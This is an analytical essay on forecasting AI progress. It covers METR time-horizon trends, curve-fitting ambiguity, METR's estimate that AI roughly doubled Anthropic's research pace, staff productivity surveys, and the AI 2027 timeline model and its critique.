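Tracking only the best score can also hide differences between companies. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) broke the ECI record down by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that was still running in late 2026. The rate of improvement of OpenAI's models about doubled in 2024. Anthropic's rate didn't change that year, but it rose by a similar factor in late 2025. OpenAI's models set the frontier for a while after the first speedup and Anthropic's later caught up, so the two speedups didn't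 combine to make the frontier advance at four times its original pace. The data for each company are sparse, but they suggest two separate speedups.

### Several curves fit the same past

For each measure that sped up, several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. For example, suppose a time horizon starts at 4 minutes and doubles every 7 months for the first 18 months, then every 3.5 months. A quadratic and a hyperbolic curve can each match it exactly at the start, at 18 months and at 36 months.

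| Year | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines | 4 min | 9.8 min | 24 min | 2.4 h | 14 h | 151 h | 1,620 h |
| Quadratic | 4 min | 7.8 min | 24 min | 1.9 h | 14 h | 406 h | 26,000 h |
| Hyperbolic | 4 min | 8.6 min | 24 min | 1.6 h | 14 h | 2,940 h | 27 billion h |

Over the first three years, the curves differ by at most a factor of about 1.4. METR puts the usual error in its estimates at about a factor of two in each direction, so a handful of real measurements would not be enough to distinguish the curves. Two years later, the quadratic is 16 times higher than the two lines, and the hyperbolic curve is a year from becoming infinite.

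A forecaster can be confident that progress sped up without knowing whether it is still speeding up. Forecasts more than a year or so ahead depend mainly on which curve the forecaster fits to the data.

### METR's time-horizon record

METR's original study, published in March 2025, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR noted that the pace might have increased in 2024, but it had only six data points for the faster trend. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen good arguments for much faster progress, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by that summer, but progress had not been that fast.

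METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The new tasks considerably changed the measured recent trend.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

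The first row hardly tests the new tasks, because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, the new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The old and new sets of estimates also covered slightly different models. The revision raised the pace since 2024 from about 10× a year to 17×, though the models themselves were no better than before. METR considers the new tasks an improvement but says they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

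Some errors matter much less for the trend. If people really take twice as long as METR recorded on every task, then every time horizon doubles, but the slope stays the same, because

ln(2h) = ln 2 + ln h.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were less robust, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

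An error in the human task times that grows with the length of the task would change the slope of the trend. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. On the new tasks, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which is one doubling every five months. If the long tasks take people half as long as METR thinks, the doubling time is nearly six months. ErnestScribbler points to a bias that could work the other way. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and progress would be faster than the chart shows.

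The larger problem in 2026 was that the tests were running out of tasks that models failed. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% is near or beyond the longest length tested, and a few results can change the estimate a lot. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, a 12-fold range. That range equals more than a year of progress even if horizons double every 3.6 months. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

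METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. That is roughly 10× a year, well above the original pace. But this rate is an average over several models, so it can't show whether progress in the last few months was faster or slower than in the months before. Most of the human completion times in the new test are also estimates.

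The update also tested work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff rated the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none was good enough for METR to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has too few such tasks to fit a trend. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, told *MIT Technology Review* that judgement-heavy tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

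### A slowdown that did not arrive

Ge and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from METR's earlier data. They fitted the S-curve

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where h is a model's time horizon, d is its release date and γ is the ceiling. The steepest point came out as 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

An S-curve of this kind is steepest at exactly half its ceiling. METR's estimates for models released shortly before and after the date of the steepest point were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, so the fit predicts a ceiling of around 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

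METR had already estimated 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but the interval ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours, and the model was not in Ge and colleagues' data. Opus 4.6 was much harder to reconcile with the curve, because even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, was far above the ceiling. METR's new tasks explain only a little of the gap, since they raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. Scott Alexander cites this failed Wharton forecast in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*.

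Ge and colleagues' second model, with separate S-curves for the base model and for reasoning, lasted longer. The base model's turning point was in November 2024, but reasoning's was still ahead, in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattened. If we extend METR's seven-month doubling from the last model in their data, the horizon in July would be about six hours. An S-curve can at most double after its turning point, which suggests a ceiling of around 12 hours. By November, models were completing week-long tasks, so the second forecast appears to have failed too, although METR had changed its tasks again by then.

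They had warned that all their fits were in-sample, meaning they judged each curve on the data they had fitted it to. Epoch AI's expanding-window test avoids this problem. METR gives another reason to distrust an S-curve fitted early. Before an S-curve bends, it looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce wildly different estimates of its ceiling.

Ge and colleagues said they were trying to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their broader argument, that growth will stop unless new breakthroughs keep arriving, does not depend on the date they estimated.

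### How the scale changes the shape

Part of the disagreement came from the choice of scale. Ge and colleagues fitted their single S-curve to time horizons in minutes, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithms of those horizons. The newest models dominate a fit in minutes, because a 10% error is a fraction of a second for GPT-2 but almost a quarter of an hour for GPT-5. Both errors count equally in a fit to the logarithms.

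Recent progress can look steady on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. The table compares METR's original estimates for five 2025 models, in minutes, with a line that adds about 13 minutes a month and an exponential that doubles every 5.4 months. Both curves are drawn through the first and last models.

| Model | Release in 2025 | METR's estimate | Constant gain | Constant doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
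| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| o3 | April | 94 | 78 | 69 |
| Grok 4 | July | 109 | 115 | 99 |
| GPT-5 | August | 138 | 128 | 112 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 173 | 173 | 173 |

Both curves stay well within METR's error margins, and the constant-gain curve fits slightly better. Nine months after the last model, they would reach 4.8 and 8.9 hours.

Chess ratings show the effect without any noise. Under the standard Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect an average score of

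1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with a draw counting as half a win. Suppose a chess program gains 100 points every year and keeps playing an opponent who never improves.

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating relative to opponent | −400 | −200 | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| Expected score | 9% | 24% | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| Points won per point lost | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |

The rating rises in a straight line, the expected score follows an S-curve, and the ratio of points won to points lost grows exponentially, by 78% a year. All three rows describe the same progress. The S-curve is steepest in year 4 only because the program overtakes this opponent then. Against a stronger opponent, it would be steepest later.

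Epoch AI's mathematics index uses the same kind of formula, so a straight line on the index means that the odds of solving a given question grow exponentially. Whether capability grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. For training efficiency, the natural scale is the logarithm of the compute required, because the trend in question is a straight line on that scale.

Time horizons add a complication, because lengthening them by the same factor is not always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a person needs to do it. Difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises roughly with the logarithm of that time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30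 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

The best models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up in those years may come from the tasks rather than from faster progress in AI. But this effect can't explain why horizons kept growing quickly after passing 30 minutes.

### Looking for the speed-up in real work

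Benchmarks mostly contain neat tasks that software can score. The writer and investor Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is far less capable in real work than on these tasks, and is improving much more slowly there. He compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length suggested by the same models' benchmark scores.

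Faisal puts internal horizons at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam's benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, or roughly six and nine hours. By his calculation, the forecast in the *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

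OpenAI's own reports support the claim that real work is harder. According to Faisal, OpenAI acknowledged in the November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on those in METR's original test. Performance also varied widely between tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Without human help, they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

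That last result looks much better than a horizon of 16 minutes, but the two are compatible. METR's method assumes that the probability of success is

σ(β · (ln h − ln t)),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls. If agents succeed 80% of the time at 16 minutes and 46% of the time at just under three hours, the middle of the two-to-four-hour range on a logarithmic scale, then β is about 0.65 and h is about 2.2 hours. Moving from 80% to 50% reliability makes the horizon eight times longer.

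The 80% threshold therefore accounts for only some of the contrast with METR's headline figures. If METR's week-long horizon uses its usual 50% standard, it is still about 18 times as long as 2.2 hours, counting a week as 40 hours. The comparison is rough because the figures may cover different models and tasks.

OpenAI had sounded more optimistic in the September instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026). It announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This doesn't contradict Naam, because a system can complete some tasks of that length and still fail at many much shorter ones. OpenAI also said that agents were succeeding more often at increasingly complex work, but that overall research progress would probably grow more slowly than its measures of code and experiments.

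Naam's addendum lists three objections to his argument, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. He converted ECI scores into benchmark horizons for these models, so any error in the conversion changes the size of the gap. Running the same models on METR's tasks and on a sample of the companies' own work would allow a direct comparison.

Another objection is that some tasks people give to AI may be impossible, for instance because the request is unclear or a file is missing. Even a small share of these can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of one hour. If 15% of tasks are impossible at every length, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its measured 80% horizon falls to 15 minutes. Reports of internal performance would be more useful if they included how often experienced employees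 fail at the same tasks.

The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company has published less. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026, which gives the objection some support. But a faster rise in capability scores does not show how well the models handle messy work.

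METR itself warned against reading its chart as a measure of real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that METR's original paper listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, including automatic scoring. METR's human testers also start without the background knowledge that employees have, so a two-hour task in its test is closer to two hours of work for a new hire. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when software scored it. Horizons can be even shorter for physical work. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

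These differences explain why real-world horizons are shorter, but they need not affect the pace of progress. If real-world horizons are always a thirtieth as long as benchmark horizons, both still double equally often. Naam's evidence on growth therefore matters more for detecting a break in the trend than the size of the gap. If the gap is widening, part of the speed-up is confined to tasks that software can check.

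The evidence for a widening gap is still thin. It covers only a few months at one company, and the mix of tasks may have changed during that time. OpenAI says researchers have been giving agents harder work as the agents improve. If a one-hour task in October was harder than a one-hour task in June, the measured horizon would grow more slowly than the agents' ability. A company could check for this by giving each new model the same sample of real tasks.

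## Working out how much of a speed-up is due to AI

A company's models can start improving faster because AI is helping its researchers. The cause could also be more chips, more staff, a new training method or training aimed at the tests. Only AI's help creates a feedback loop, in which better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. To estimate how much AI contributed, researchers have to rule out or subtract the other causes, and AI companies don't publish most of the figures needed to do that.

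### Other reasons for a faster rise

The ECI rises roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so its pace depends on

growth rate of training compute + growth rate of training efficiency + any gain from benchmark tuning.

AI's help with research affects the second term, efficiency growth. Faster growth in training compute affects the first term, and is the easiest cause to check because a company knows how much compute it used. If compute normally grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, compute would have to grow 75-fold a year to double the overall growth rate on its own, which would be obvious in the company's records.

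Extra staff and extra compute for experiments are harder to separate from AI's help, because they also raise efficiency. Hiring at the usual rate is already part of the old trend, so only faster hiring can cause a speed-up. If labour and experiments matter equally, so that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to the square root of labour, doubling the number of researchers relative to trend makes efficiency grow 1.41 times as fast. With the same figures for compute and efficiency, overall progress speeds up by only 17%.

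Timing helps to identify the effect of new training methods. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst argues that the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools were good enough to help researchers much. Epoch AI dates the speed-up to April 2024, so the tools would have reached that point in October 2025 at the earliest. Popst suspects that scaling up expensive new methods gave a temporary boost. His evidence about coding tools is anecdotal, but AI's help is unlikely to explain the 2024 acceleration. A second acceleration that began in late 2025 could have a different cause.

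### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to separate these causes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

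METR also saw scores for unreleased models and the dates when those models became available to most employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

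| Estimate | Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9× |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8× |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, with 1.3× or 3× no surprise |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from choices such as what to assume about the spread of task difficulty. According to Brinsa, most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. On the public evidence alone, the pace of progress could have almost tripled or barely changed.

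METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4×. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, and including the other companies' models could hide some of Anthropic's real progress. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the newest scores depend on the few questions models still get wrong.

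Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that METR could not publish its estimates of algorithmic progress, several key intermediate measures, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been the most direct evidence of a break in training efficiency. Without them, outsiders have to infer a break from scores that rose faster while training compute did not grow any faster.

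Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question. Readers still have to take METR's headline judgement largely on trust, because the public figures would also support a much smaller speed-up.

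### The estimate that AI causes 80% of it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. Anthropic redacted the reasons for this subjective estimate.

The 80% is AI's share of the extra speed, not of all progress. If the pace has doubled, AI adds 0.8 times the old pace, and progress without AI would be running at 1.2 times the old pace. If the pace is 1.4 times the old one, AI adds 0.32, and if it is 2.9 times, AI adds 1.52. AI's contribution therefore varies almost fivefold even if the 80% is exactly right.

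The percentage of a speed-up due to AI is also ambiguous when causes multiply each other. Suppose extra hiring multiplies research effort by 1.5 and AI doubles everyone's productivity, so research effort triples from 1 unit to 3. Taking AI away would remove 1.5 of the 2 units gained, or 75%. But AI without the extra hiring would have added only 1 unit, or 50%. On a logarithmic scale, AI's share is 63%. All three answers are valid, so an estimate like METR's is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

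Anthropic's employees did not agree on the cause either. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". So the acceleration so far comes mostly from people working with AI.

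Part of the late-2025 rise may have been Anthropic catching up, since nostalgebraist's breakdown dates OpenAI's speed-up to 2024. If Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, its scores would have started rising faster then even without better AI tools. METR warns that an unusually slow period before October 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is.

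### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra estimates how much. Like the people who wrote the assessment, she works at METR, but she did not work on it or see the unredacted version.

**Efficiency has to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast.** If compute supplied a share s of the old pace and keeps growing at the same rate, efficiency growth has to speed up by a factor of

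1 + 1/(1 − s)

to double the total. This is 2.5 if s is a third and 3 if s is a half. The calculation assumes that the score measures effective compute, so that better methods and extra compute raise it equally. Cotra widens the range to 2–3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

**That takes 4 to 9 times the labour.** Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so making them faster does not speed up discovery in proportion. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula in which labour and experimental compute matter equally,

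pace of discovery = labour^0.5 × experimental compute^0.5.

If AI increases only labour, labour has to rise by the square of the required speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times needs 4 to 9 times as much labour. This range depends heavily on the exponent for labour, which is 0.5 here. Kwa cites an estimate of 0.55, and earlier figures on spending suggest about a third.

| Exponent on labour | Efficiency growth 2× as fast | 2.5× as fast | 3× as fast |
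|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 8× labour | 16× | 27× |
| 0.5 | 4× | 6.3× | 9× |
| 0.55 | 3.5× | 5.3× | 7.4× |

Kwa concludes that doubling the speed of research and development requires researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive. His figure is below most of Cotra's range, partly because he applies the exponent directly to a doubling, without first allowing for the progress that comes from larger training runs.

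The formula also assumes labour can partly substitute for experiments. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, extra labour could at most double the pace of discovery, so a 2.5-fold increase would be impossible unless AI also reduced the compute that experiments need or made them more informative. METR's finding, if correct, is therefore some evidence against a severe shortage of compute for experiments.

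AI's help has to keep increasing to sustain the faster pace, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra estimates that the necessary boost to labour may be about tenfold after several months, but she stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

Jones's research equation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose research effort used to triple every year, roughly as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, and that this kept efficiency growing steadily. If efficiency now grows m times as fast for t years, and doubling research effort doubles the pace of discovery, then effort has to be m × 3^((m − 1)t) times as high as on its old path. With an exponent of 0.5 on labour, the labour boost is the square of that:

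(m × 3^((m − 1)t))².

| Time at the faster pace | Start | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth 2× as fast | 4× labour | 6.9× | 12× | 36× |
| 2.5× as fast | 6.3× | 14× | 32× | 169× |

Cotra's tenfold boost matches about five months of doubled efficiency growth. A full year at 2.5 times the old rate would take a 169-fold boost, far more than Anthropic's staff have reported. One explanation for the gap is that AI did not drive the acceleration for the whole year, which fits METR's view of late 2025. Another is that the rate of progress less than doubled. The difficulty of finding improvements may also be rising more slowly than the equation assumes.

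### What staff reports are worth

Anthropic staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls in October 2026. Their average answer was that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra thinks this fits her estimate surprisingly well. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. Kwa describes a randomised experiment that METR ran in early 2025, in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually slowed them by about 20%. Inexperience with the tools explains some of that error, so it may not apply to Anthropic's staff. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). Their absence probably made the measured benefit too small. It was also hard to record how long each task took when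 developers ran several AI agents at once.

In May 2026, METR criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse choice of answers. METR also noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the risk report relied substantially on evidence that was not public. Anthropic had cited the survey in arguing that the risk from automated research was very low, so weak surveys can understate AI's effect as well as exaggerate it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

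People can also mean different things by "four times as productive." Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test. The claim is true if Anthropic would be as happy with its current AI assistance as with no AI and every technical employee working four hours for each hour that passes, including in meetings and while thinking. The essay describes a gain of that size as very unlikely. Someone who finishes a coding task in a quarter of the time could honestly report a fourfold gain and still fall far short of this standard.

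Code output provides a check that does not depend on anyone's impression of their own speed. Kwa reports that code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. If coding was half of a researcher's work and AI helped with nothing else, an eightfold rise gives

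8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

times the research output. Programmers in METR's 2025 experiment wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a very wide margin of error. Adjusting for this and for less help with important code brings Kwa's estimate down to about 2. He settles on 2.5, and notes that help with other work would raise it.

Cotra's first two steps can also be run in reverse to estimate the overall pace that a gain in labour could produce. The last column below uses an exponent of 0.5 and assumes that compute supplied between a third and a half of the old pace. The figures don't account for improvements getting harder to find, so they are too high for a speed-up that has already lasted several months.

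| Source | Period | Gain in labour | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff survey | March 2026 | 4× | 1.5–1.7× |
| *My picture of the present in AI* | Before the Mythos announcement | 1.6× | 1.1–1.2× |
| Kwa's estimate from code | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.5× | 1.3–1.4× |
| Anthropic Slack polls | October 2026 | 12× | 2.2–2.6× |

*My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate, covers only research engineering. Of the four estimates, only the Slack polls imply a doubling. Kwa's estimate fits METR's 1.4× figure better than its 1.9× figure, but it describes the spring, and AI may have been helping much more by October.

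Self-reports may be more useful for tracking change than for measuring the size of the gain. According to a thread that wunan quoted on LessWrong, heavy users at Anthropic reported a median gain of 2× in late 2025. If people exaggerated by the same factor in both late 2025 and October 2026, the sixfold rise to 12× would still be real. But the two figures come from different groups and probably different questions. Asking the same staff the same question every few months would give much better evidence.

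### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risk as its models improve, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In Cotra's summary, the threshold has two conditions. Overall progress must reach, or the company must expect it to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI automation must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

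In April 2026 Anthropic said it was "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August the company considered its research significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the August report was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

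METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic already has.

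She may be right, but the public evidence does not establish it. The policy refers to the *fastest* sustained earlier rate, whereas METR compares recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period included a slow stretch, the ratio to the fastest rate is lower than 1.9. The answer also depends on whether AI has to account for the full doubling. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.7. Cotra's summary sets an easier test, in which total progress has to double and AI only has to be a plausible cause.

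### One jump or a faster trend

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges that, judging by the public models alone, scores could instead have jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise risen at their old pace.

He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. They also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7× in Anthropic's own Haiku report to 1.9×. METR is more cautious and, by Brinsa's account, found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. That is reasonable, because after a jump the later models should fall back to the old slope.

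The table shows why the timing of the models matters. It lists progress since October 2025, measured in years of progress at the old pace, and the total after 12 months is 1.9 years in every row.

| Months since October 2025 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump in month 6 | 0.25 | 1.65 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Temporary speed-up that ends after a year | 0.48 | 1.43 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Permanently faster exponential | 0.48 | 1.43 | 1.9 | 2.85 |
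| Super-exponential growth, with the pace rising steadily | 0.31 | 1.26 | 1.9 | 3.5 |

The jump differs most from the other paths in the middle of the year, and models from those months provide evidence against it. But a temporary speed-up and a permanently faster exponential are identical all year. Super-exponential growth is never more than about 0.2 years behind those two paths, and that gap is too small to detect when the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one.

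METR's findings therefore fit a lasting speed-up better than a single jump, but they can't show whether the faster pace will fade, hold or keep rising, and neither can the estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration. If AI's help stopped growing, the pace would drift back towards its old level. For the pace to keep rising on its own, each one-point gain in ECI would have to raise research productivity by about 15%, on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Anthropic could test this by measuring how much each new model speeds up a fixed set of research projects, and could publish the results.

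## Making a forecast, and how recent forecasts fared

Outsiders can't yet tell whether the faster pace at Anthropic will last, so forecasters have to estimate how likely each possibility is. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published its models and corrected them in public. Its 2025 scenario predicted faster progress than occurred that year, and its 2026 model then underestimated the pace.

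### Doublings that keep getting shorter

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. A supporting model estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The model started with the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time in 2025, about 15 minutes, and projected when that length would reach what each forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need.

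The forecasters gave 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The time horizon after t months is

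h(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58),

where the exponent is ln 2 / ln 0.9. The table compares this curve with one that keeps doubling every 4.5 months.

| Months | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 15 min | 1.9 h | 38 h | 9,900 h | 14 million h |
| Steady doubling | 15 min | 1.6 h | 10 h | 64 h | 161 h |

The time until the singularity is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each successive doubling time shrinks, here 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. It would be 90 months if doubling times shrank by 5% each time, and 30 months if they shrank by 15%.

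On the shrinking-doublings curve, the forecasters' other choices hardly affect the arrival date. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. That 80-fold difference in working hours changes the date by less than eight months, compared with 28 months under steady doubling.

### Why horizons might accelerate without help from AI

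The group modelled AI's help with research separately, but it had other reasons to expect each doubling to take less time than the last. Long projects depend on skills such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, and someone who can manage a month-long project already has most of the skills for a year-long one. Short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which carries over less well. The forecasters guessed that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be half as hard as going from one-hour to week-long tasks. Each of these steps takes roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so the guess matches each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

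They also argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon. If AI can reach that level with a finite amount of effective compute, horizons must at some point grow faster than any exponential. This doesn't show when the acceleration starts. Lifland later guessed from his own programming experience that the acceleration would become substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months, which would mean the original curve rose too steeply for short tasks.

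The curve relates time horizons to effective compute, so time horizons could rise sharply even if training efficiency and training compute both kept growing at their old rates. If the group's argument is right, accelerating time horizons are therefore weak evidence that efficiency growth has sped up.

### titotal's critique and the reply

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist under the pseudonym titotal, objected to nearly every part of this model. Language models learn from examples, and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long projects, so long tasks might be harder for AI than the group assumed. The recent speed-up in time horizons could also have been a move to a faster exponential, or a short-lived boost from training models as agents.

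Companies had begun to release models sooner after training them, which brought recent release dates closer together and made progress look faster than it was. This was a reason to discount the apparent acceleration, but the group had used it as evidence of acceleration in one of its arguments. Lifland agreed to remove that argument.

The model also fitted the past badly. When titotal ran it backwards, its formula for how much AI helps research implied that AI tools had slowed algorithmic research in 2022 to about 0.6 times its normal speed. With that formula included, the median super-exponential curve missed METR's historical data. Even the case labelled "exponential" was super-exponential, because AI's help made growth speed up.

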